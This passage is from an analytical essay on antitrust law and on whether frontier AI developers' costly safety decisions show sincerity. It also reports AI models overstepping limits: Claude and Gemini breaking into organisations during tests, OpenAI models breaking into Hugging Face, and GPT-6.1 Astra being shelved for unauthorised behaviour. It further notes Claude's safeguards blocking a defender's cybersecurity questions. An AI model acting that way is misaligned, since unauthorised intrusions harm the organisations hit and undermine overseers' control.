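The Justice Department and the FTC could reduce the uncertainty without Congress. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry into whether to replace them. Several respondents asked for clearer protection for AI safety work. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, wanted guidance that covered safety testing and standards. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that unclear rules do the most harm by discouraging companies from starting projects.

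The venture capital firm a16z proposed a more exact boundary in its *Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026). It wanted explicit protection for evaluating AI models and sharing information about misuse, but thought that exchanges of plans for future prices, output and innovation "should remain highly suspect". This would suit a start-up investor, whose companies gain from shared tests and lose if the leading developers coordinate their releases. The boundary is also sensible for most safety work, since evaluators need not reveal release dates to rivals.

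Felstead wants the agencies to go further and describe when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. That would help, but guidance mainly covers when the agencies themselves will sue. It would not bind judges, state attorneys general or the four subscribers in California.

### Article 101 in Europe

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union, where they also have many customers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement on the pace of AI progress would fit that description even more closely than it fits the American idea of an output limit. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

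In principle, European law allows companies to defend any restrictive agreement by its benefits. They must show that the agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in the market.

Two cases show how this might apply to a pause. Irish beef processors planned to cut their industry's capacity by about 25% because it had too many plants. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that the plan restricted competition by its purpose, even though the industry was in crisis, and left the Irish courts to assess its benefits. But in 1999 the European Commission had let Europe's main washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, counting the environmental benefits to society as well as buyers' savings on electricity.

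The washing machine decision is more encouraging for AI developers than the American engineers case. An agreement to withhold a particular dangerous kind of model is fairly close to the washing machine agreement, and customers would share in the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. A general slowdown is more like the beef plan, and the benefit of a slowdown would also be harder to prove than a washing machine's electricity savings.

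Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, draws a similar distinction. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they do not make it harder for other companies to enter the market or grow, but sees more risk in coordination that restricts innovation. He adds that the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market. Developers that jointly paused this work could not argue that the act required it, so they would have to justify the pause under Article 101.

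## What costs those who warn of competition have accepted

A careful developer and a cartel could ask for many of the same rules, so a company's motives are hard to tell from its proposal. The losses it has already borne for the sake of its claim, or would bear under the rule it proposes, are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both borne some losses, but most were small compared with what each could gain from public trust.

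### When a cost is good evidence

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) when a costly act can reveal something that words cannot. In his example, an employer cannot tell productive workers, who are worth 2, from others, who are worth 1. It pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of schooling, y, and 1 to everyone else. That schooling costs less productive workers y and productive workers y/2. If y is 1.5, less productive workers don't get the schooling, because they would pay 1.5 to earn an extra 1, while productive workers do, because they pay only 0.75. The schooling separates the two groups even if it teaches them nothing. If y is 0.5, everyone gets the schooling, so the employer learns nothing from it.

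The same reasoning applies to a developer that says competition is dangerous and then delays a model. Let k be what the delay costs the company, g any commercial benefit the delay brings by itself, and v what being believed is worth. A sincere company also values the added safety, at b. An insincere company will refuse to delay only if k is greater than v + g, and a sincere one will delay only if k is less than v + g + b. The delay therefore separates them when:

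v + g < k < v + g + b

Suppose that g is $0.5 billion and b is $2 billion. The table shows three cases, all with invented numbers.

| Cost of the delay (k) | Value of being believed (v) | Sincere company | Insincere company | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $1 billion | Delays | Refuses | A delay is strong evidence of sincerity |
| $3 billion | $4 billion | Delays | Delays | Nothing |
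| $5 billion | $1 billion | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |

To estimate how much a company gave up, it helps to ask who bore the loss, whether the company can reverse its decision, and whether the decision was also profitable. A loss that falls on customers does not test the company's sincerity. If the company can reverse the decision, it can stop bearing the loss once people believe it. And if the decision was also profitable, an insincere company might have made it anyway.

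For a frontier developer, v can be very large, because trust helps with hiring, sales and lawmakers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported before Anthropic's share offering that investors expected the company to be worth more than $1 trillion. At that valuation, a 1% rise in the share price is worth $10 billion to the owners, which is more than most acts of caution cost.

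But a reputation for worrying about AI can also hurt a company. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly back SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law. The law exempted companies with revenue of $500 million or less, but Anthropic was already above that threshold. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, responded by accusing the company's co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering". When being believed brings political trouble, v may be low or even negative, so an act that requires fairly little sacrifice can still be informative.

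### Six costs that developers have borne

| Decision | Who paid | Can the company reverse it? | Commercial benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos, February to June | Anthropic; customers who had to wait | No, the lost months are gone | Publicity and a lower risk of lawsuits |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February | Anthropic | Only in part, since the government must also agree | A surge of public support |
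| OpenAI pauses training, September | OpenAI; customers who had to wait | It has resumed, but cannot recover the time | Repairs to its systems and reputation |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | OpenAI; customers who had to wait | Largely, by releasing a successor | Avoids selling an unreliable agent |
| OpenAI postpones its share offering | OpenAI; staff and investors who wanted to sell shares | Yes, it can sell shares later | Time to reduce its losses |
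| Anthropic delays training by at least six weeks, November | Anthropic; customers who will get the next model later | It chooses when to start, but cannot recover the time | Better protection against theft |

The limited release of Mythos is probably the best evidence in the table. Amodei disclosed in October that Anthropic had its first models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime it offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months. American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, so a company that cared only about sales would have had a strong reason to release sooner.

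It is unclear how much the wait cost Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company told investors customers wanted more computing than it could supply. It might therefore have struggled to offer a large new model to everyone in February. An early release might also have provoked the government, which forced Fable 5 off the market in June even though that model had stronger safeguards. Because the restriction applied to customers, it need not have slowed Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz accepts that the company's safety decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations, some of them invisible to the public, forced several of them.

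The dispute with the Pentagon threatened a larger loss. In late February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which effectively blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said this was because Amodei refused to remove safeguards from the company's model, according to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Anthropic's own defence contract was worth $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so the greater danger was losing military contractors as customers. *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said Boeing was free to use Anthropic's models for commercial jets but not for fighters.

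The dispute won Anthropic some public support, and supporters chalked messages of encouragement outside its headquarters. But nobody could have counted on that support to outweigh the loss of government business. Part of the damage came from a mistake. A leaked memo in which Amodei attacked Trump and OpenAI angered officials who had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, and he apologised for it. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will risk business for a principle, but that principle concerned military use of AI, so the dispute is little evidence of whether the company believes competition is dangerous.

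OpenAI's pause in September and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are more relevant, because both gave competitors a chance to gain on it. But a company indifferent to the risks of competition might have done the same. OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face, and the company needed to find out what had gone wrong. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, which included unauthorised behaviour. Customers also do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, which limited the loss.

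The postponed share offering is much weaker evidence. Altman cited safety and the need for more cooperation between industry and government, but The American Conservative suspects that OpenAI's growing losses were part of the reason. OpenAI can sell its shares next year, possibly at a better price. The delay also did not by itself slow the development of any model.

### Six weeks without training

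Anthropic's latest delay shows that a cost can be hard to measure from outside. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

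Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The company also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. These objections are fair, though embedded evaluators might answer them in future by confirming the dates.

There is better evidence that the delay was real. In October, before going public, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* adds that Anthropic told investors it did this to protect the model and its other intellectual property from theft, which a company that cared only about profit would also want.

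The delay also costs Anthropic much less than six weeks of business, because it can keep selling Opus 5.5, released in September, and Fable 5.2, released in November. Customers want more computing than Anthropic has, so it can use some of the idle training capacity to serve them.

Even with the delay, Anthropic is still progressing faster than it used to. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If all progress stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed, which is 77% more than a full year. The delay's true effect is smaller because other work continues.

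Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, a stock index provider, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, so index funds had to buy the shares.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build a more capable one. Amodei proposes a legal minimum four to six times as long, which would apply to his rivals too. Anthropic's voluntary wait exempts work on alignment, security and safety. As Tech Trenches notes, Anthropic decides which work qualifies, and much research could plausibly count as either safety or capability work.

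### Computing bills that continue during a pause

Anthropic has also made expensive commitments that give it reasons not to slow down. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that in a confidential prospectus the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over ten years:

| Partner | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Largely not |
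| Google | $111.1 billion | No, it must pay whatever it uses |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No, it must pay whatever it uses |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not stated |

The first four add up to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total. If Anthropic paid that $414 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $113 million a day, whether or not it was training anything.

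Later totals are higher. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* takes its figure, which covers commitments through 2045, from an updated prospectus. The published estimates cover different periods and mix fixed payments with possible ones, so Anthropic's obligations did not necessarily rise by $377 billion in two months. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains these differences for two earlier figures.

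The contracts don't require Anthropic to build more capable models. It could use the same chips to serve customers or study safety. But Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. In a long halt, the company would have to find another use for about two thirds of its capacity.

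Some of the financing penalises slow growth more directly. Anthropic may pay part of its Broadcom leases with up to $42 billion in notes that convert into shares. The notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% if the company fails to meet certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would add about $1.7 billion a year. Caution could therefore cost Anthropic more when its sales are weak.

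The company would bear these costs itself and could not easily escape them, but they are not evidence of insincerity, because a developer would need computing whether it wanted to lead for the sake of safety or only to make money. The commitments matter more for the future because they raise k, the cost of a later pause. A higher k makes a promise to stop less reliable, though it would also make an actual stop more convincing.

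The share offering has a similar effect. It brought Anthropic $81 billion, so it was a gain rather than an accepted cost. Straight Arrow News expected analysts to call the company too slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger product. But shareholders cannot easily force a change. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders collectively hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Anthropic had also raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $132 billion of it. Its cash and its control over its own board elections allow it some caution.

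Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but expects other pacing measures to be industry-wide, and that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. Anthropic warned investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this, which is hard to reconcile with a long voluntary slowdown of the same research.

Anthropic also told investors in a filing that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because shareholders are more likely to sue over a risk a company left out than one it exaggerated. Long lists of risks are also common in such filings, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News.

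### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

The most detailed public argument about Anthropic's sincerity took place in October. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, was dissatisfied with Anthropic's response to criticism of its draft bill and listed nine of the company's actions that he thought contradicted its warnings. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had been costly for the company and good for safety.

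| What Calvin listed | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips; about $500 billion in computing deals; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | These are ordinary business and came before his call to slow down |
| Dropping the promise to slow down or stop alone; a weaker compliance framework without binding rules on internal use | The company needs flexibility |
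| A letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on misconfigured tests; a comment that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei's main defence is that the race to the top works far better for a company at the frontier. If he is right, buying chips and using Claude for research are part of the safety strategy. But an insincere company would do the same things as a sincere one, so Calvin's first four items cannot settle whether the company is sincere.

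Amodei's point about timing is incomplete. The contracts with Google and Amazon began in the spring, before the September essay. But on 26 October, five days after his reply, Anthropic's partners announced a $63 billion deal to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Although the deal may finance leases Anthropic had already agreed to, it shows that the expansion continued after his call to slow down.

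The comment about second place is hard to reconcile with what Amodei later wrote. He said in a footnote to his November essay that a race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. If a company in second place can still influence others, losing some of a lead harms safety less than the comment implied.

凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports another of Calvin's arguments, that Anthropic's employees would have condemned OpenAI for the same nine acts. Swapping the companies in this way is a useful check on bias, and it applies to praise as well. Anyone who thinks Anthropic's six-week delay proves good faith should give OpenAI similar credit for its pause.

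Some of Amodei's nine items are stronger evidence than others. The strongest are Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon, the biological filters, and the refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. The filters have annoyed scientists and helped competitors win customers. Amodei says Anthropic gave up significant short-term business by refusing those sales, and that as far as he knows no other frontier developer has done the same.

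His support for limits on exporting chips to China is a more ambiguous example of accepting a cost. It has caused problems with suppliers that disagree, but the limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Publishing long reports on a model's risks takes effort but also attracts safety-minded customers and staff.

The largest financial cost may be the company's recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, the contribution would be worth $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. Existing shareholders bear the cost because they now own a smaller share of the company. The contribution suggests that the owners want more than personal profit, but a company could make the same gift without being any more careful about AI.

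The record on admitting failures is also mixed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. In September, Google disclosed similar break-ins by Gemini, about four months after they happened and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Anthropic was more forthcoming than Google, although OpenAI's admission nine days before Anthropic's had made silence riskier. Anthropic then blamed the tests in its letter to Congress and said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, a claim it later withdrew.

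CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous author, interprets the whole record differently in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*. CA23 thinks Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research. On that reading, Anthropic has yet to make the important sacrifice, which is giving up its lead, and neither list shows whether it will. CA23 expects the lead to be under a month when Anthropic reaches that point, which would leave little time for the research.

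### Terms that would hurt the leaders

A company can also show sincerity by accepting a rule that would hurt it more than it would hurt its smaller rivals. Four possible terms are useful tests of sincerity, because a group of leading firms trying to protect itself would resist them.

| Term | Why leading developers would lose most | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models must pass the same tests as new ones | They earn the most from models already on sale | Partly accepted: its June framework would let the government restrict existing models in extreme cases |
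| Developers pay for evaluation in proportion to revenue | They would pay most of the bill | Unclear: it suggests public or pooled funding |
| Strict liability for serious harm | They have the most users and the most money to lose | Not accepted: Amodei wants liability based on fault |
| Federal law does not override state law | They would lose protection from tougher state rules | Accepted for most safety rules in November, after the October draft would have overridden some |

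OpenAI is harder to judge by these terms because its November plan does not yet commit the company to any of them. In June, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure supporters of SB 53.

Testing existing models would matter most to companies with successful products, because they would lose current sales if a regulator found that an old model was as dangerous as a new one. When the government withdrew Fable 5, Anthropic pointed to older models with the same abilities, but it has not asked for a full review of every existing model, including its own. Offering to accept such a review would make its warnings about competition more convincing.

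A fee of 0.5% of revenue would have cost Anthropic about $175 million on its $35 billion of revenue in the year to September, slightly less than the $200 million a year it reportedly pays Accenture. A company with $1 billion in revenue would pay $5 million. Basing the fee on revenue would therefore protect smaller companies at little extra cost to Anthropic, so agreeing to it would be poor evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, and refusing would be more revealing.

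Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants companies to pay only if they failed to take such care.

Suppose a careful developer's model still has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage to outsiders. Under a fault rule, the developer would pay nothing if a court agreed that it was careful. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $100 million on average, so it would have a reason to look for further precautions that a court might not have thought of.

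A sincere developer could still prefer the fault rule, because strict liability might discourage useful products and might bankrupt a small company after one accident it could not have prevented. But Amodei's argument that developers know far more about their models than outsiders do also supports strict liability, since a court would often struggle to judge whether a developer had been careful.

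Anthropic's changing position on state law is the clearest example of the difference between an accepted principle and a draft law. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, defended the October draft by saying that some members of Congress would not support a safety law that left the states entirely free to regulate. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Cimino's promise to protect the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and making sure developers can shut a model down.

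Cimino's explanation is plausible, because a bill has to win votes. But the draft was weaker than the existing Frontier Act in other ways too. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic feared a government that enforced rules against Anthropic more than it worried about the government's power to enforce rules on everyone. In the same discussion, Charlie Bullock offered the more sympathetic reason that a president who disliked a particular company might abuse emergency powers. Anthropic had good grounds for that fear after the Pentagon dispute.

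Supporting a proposed law also has a lower expected cost if the law is unlikely to pass. If a term would cost a company $5 billion but has a 10% chance of becoming law, the expected cost of supporting it is only $500 million. The November essay may therefore be better evidence of what Anthropic would like in principle than of what it would accept in practice. The private draft may be a better guide to the latter. Its lobbyists' requests when Congress is close to a vote will be more informative than either document.

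The waiting period of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan would fall mainly on companies that had just made a large gain in capability, so it would hurt a leader more than a follower. This counts in his favour, though binding OpenAI and Google would offset part of the harm to Anthropic.

### What the public would pay

A slower pace would hurt other people as well as developers. A company's willingness to impose losses on others is no evidence of its sincerity, but those losses still matter to whether the rule is a good one.

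Higher prices are the easiest of these costs to estimate. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. A business spending $1,000 a month on Opus 5 would save about $400 a month on the same work, so a 90-day delay in releasing the newer model would cost it about $1,200. Slower competition could also reduce the pressure on developers to pass savings on to customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. That leaves considerable room for lower prices, although research and other expenses take up much of that margin.

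Delayed benefits are harder to measure. Better models may speed up medical research, and patients cannot get back the months they spend waiting for a treatment. Amodei (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*) conceded in August that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. If he is right, the public has so far lost less from a short delay than the companies' predictions imply, but it could lose more as models improve.

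Safety measures that make attacks harder can also keep useful tools from defenders. Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's models because Claude's safeguards blocked broad questions about cybersecurity, according to The American Conservative. The company instead used GLM, an openly available Chinese model.

These costs may still be worth accepting. Suppose a 90-day wait costs the public $20 billion in higher prices and delayed benefits, and a serious failure would cause $500 billion in damage, which is within the range Amodei fears. The wait is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of that failure by more than four percentage points. Both dollar figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a 90-day wait would reduce the risk.

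### What accepted costs cannot show

A company's refusal to stop alone is weak evidence that it is insincere. In June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause but would not stop unless its rivals did. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that the company would never have to keep. But in the race models, a company that sincerely fears disaster would also refuse, because stopping alone may only give the lead to a rival.

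So stopping alone is stronger evidence of sincerity than refusing to stop is of insincerity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of sincere companies and 5% of insincere ones would stop alone. Someone who began undecided, at 50%, should raise the probability that a company is sincere to 80% after seeing it stop, but lower it only to 46% after seeing it refuse.

The test also treats a company as if it had a single motive. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, some of whom work on safety while others sell products or lobby Congress. The people who held back Mythos may not be the ones who drafted the October bill. It may therefore be more useful to ask which decisions the cautious employees can win. Judging by the record, they appear to win more often when caution means a delay of a few weeks or months than when it requires a long-term commitment.

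The claim could be false even if the people making it are completely sincere. Albergotti judged in 2025, after years of reporting on companies, that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, also believes that Anthropic's employees are worried, but he calls the company's position hypocritical because its building AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so. People can sincerely overestimate a danger or their own ability to handle it, and believing they can handle it is convenient for anyone running a frontier developer.

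The critics' statements deserve the same scrutiny. The investor Gavin Baker said in August that Amodei's warnings had fuelled a public backlash, particularly against data centres, and asked him to be a more positive advocate for the industry. Investors in AI can lose money if such a backlash delays construction. Sacks argued that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules those groups want. That is sometimes true, but he gave up nothing by saying it.

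Cohere and Perplexity could give better evidence of their motives by supporting strict liability, or a revenue-based fee that they would also have to pay. Nvidia could do so by accepting limits on the chips it sells to the fastest developers. Until critics accept such costs, their speeches are no better a guide to their motives than Amodei's essays are to his.
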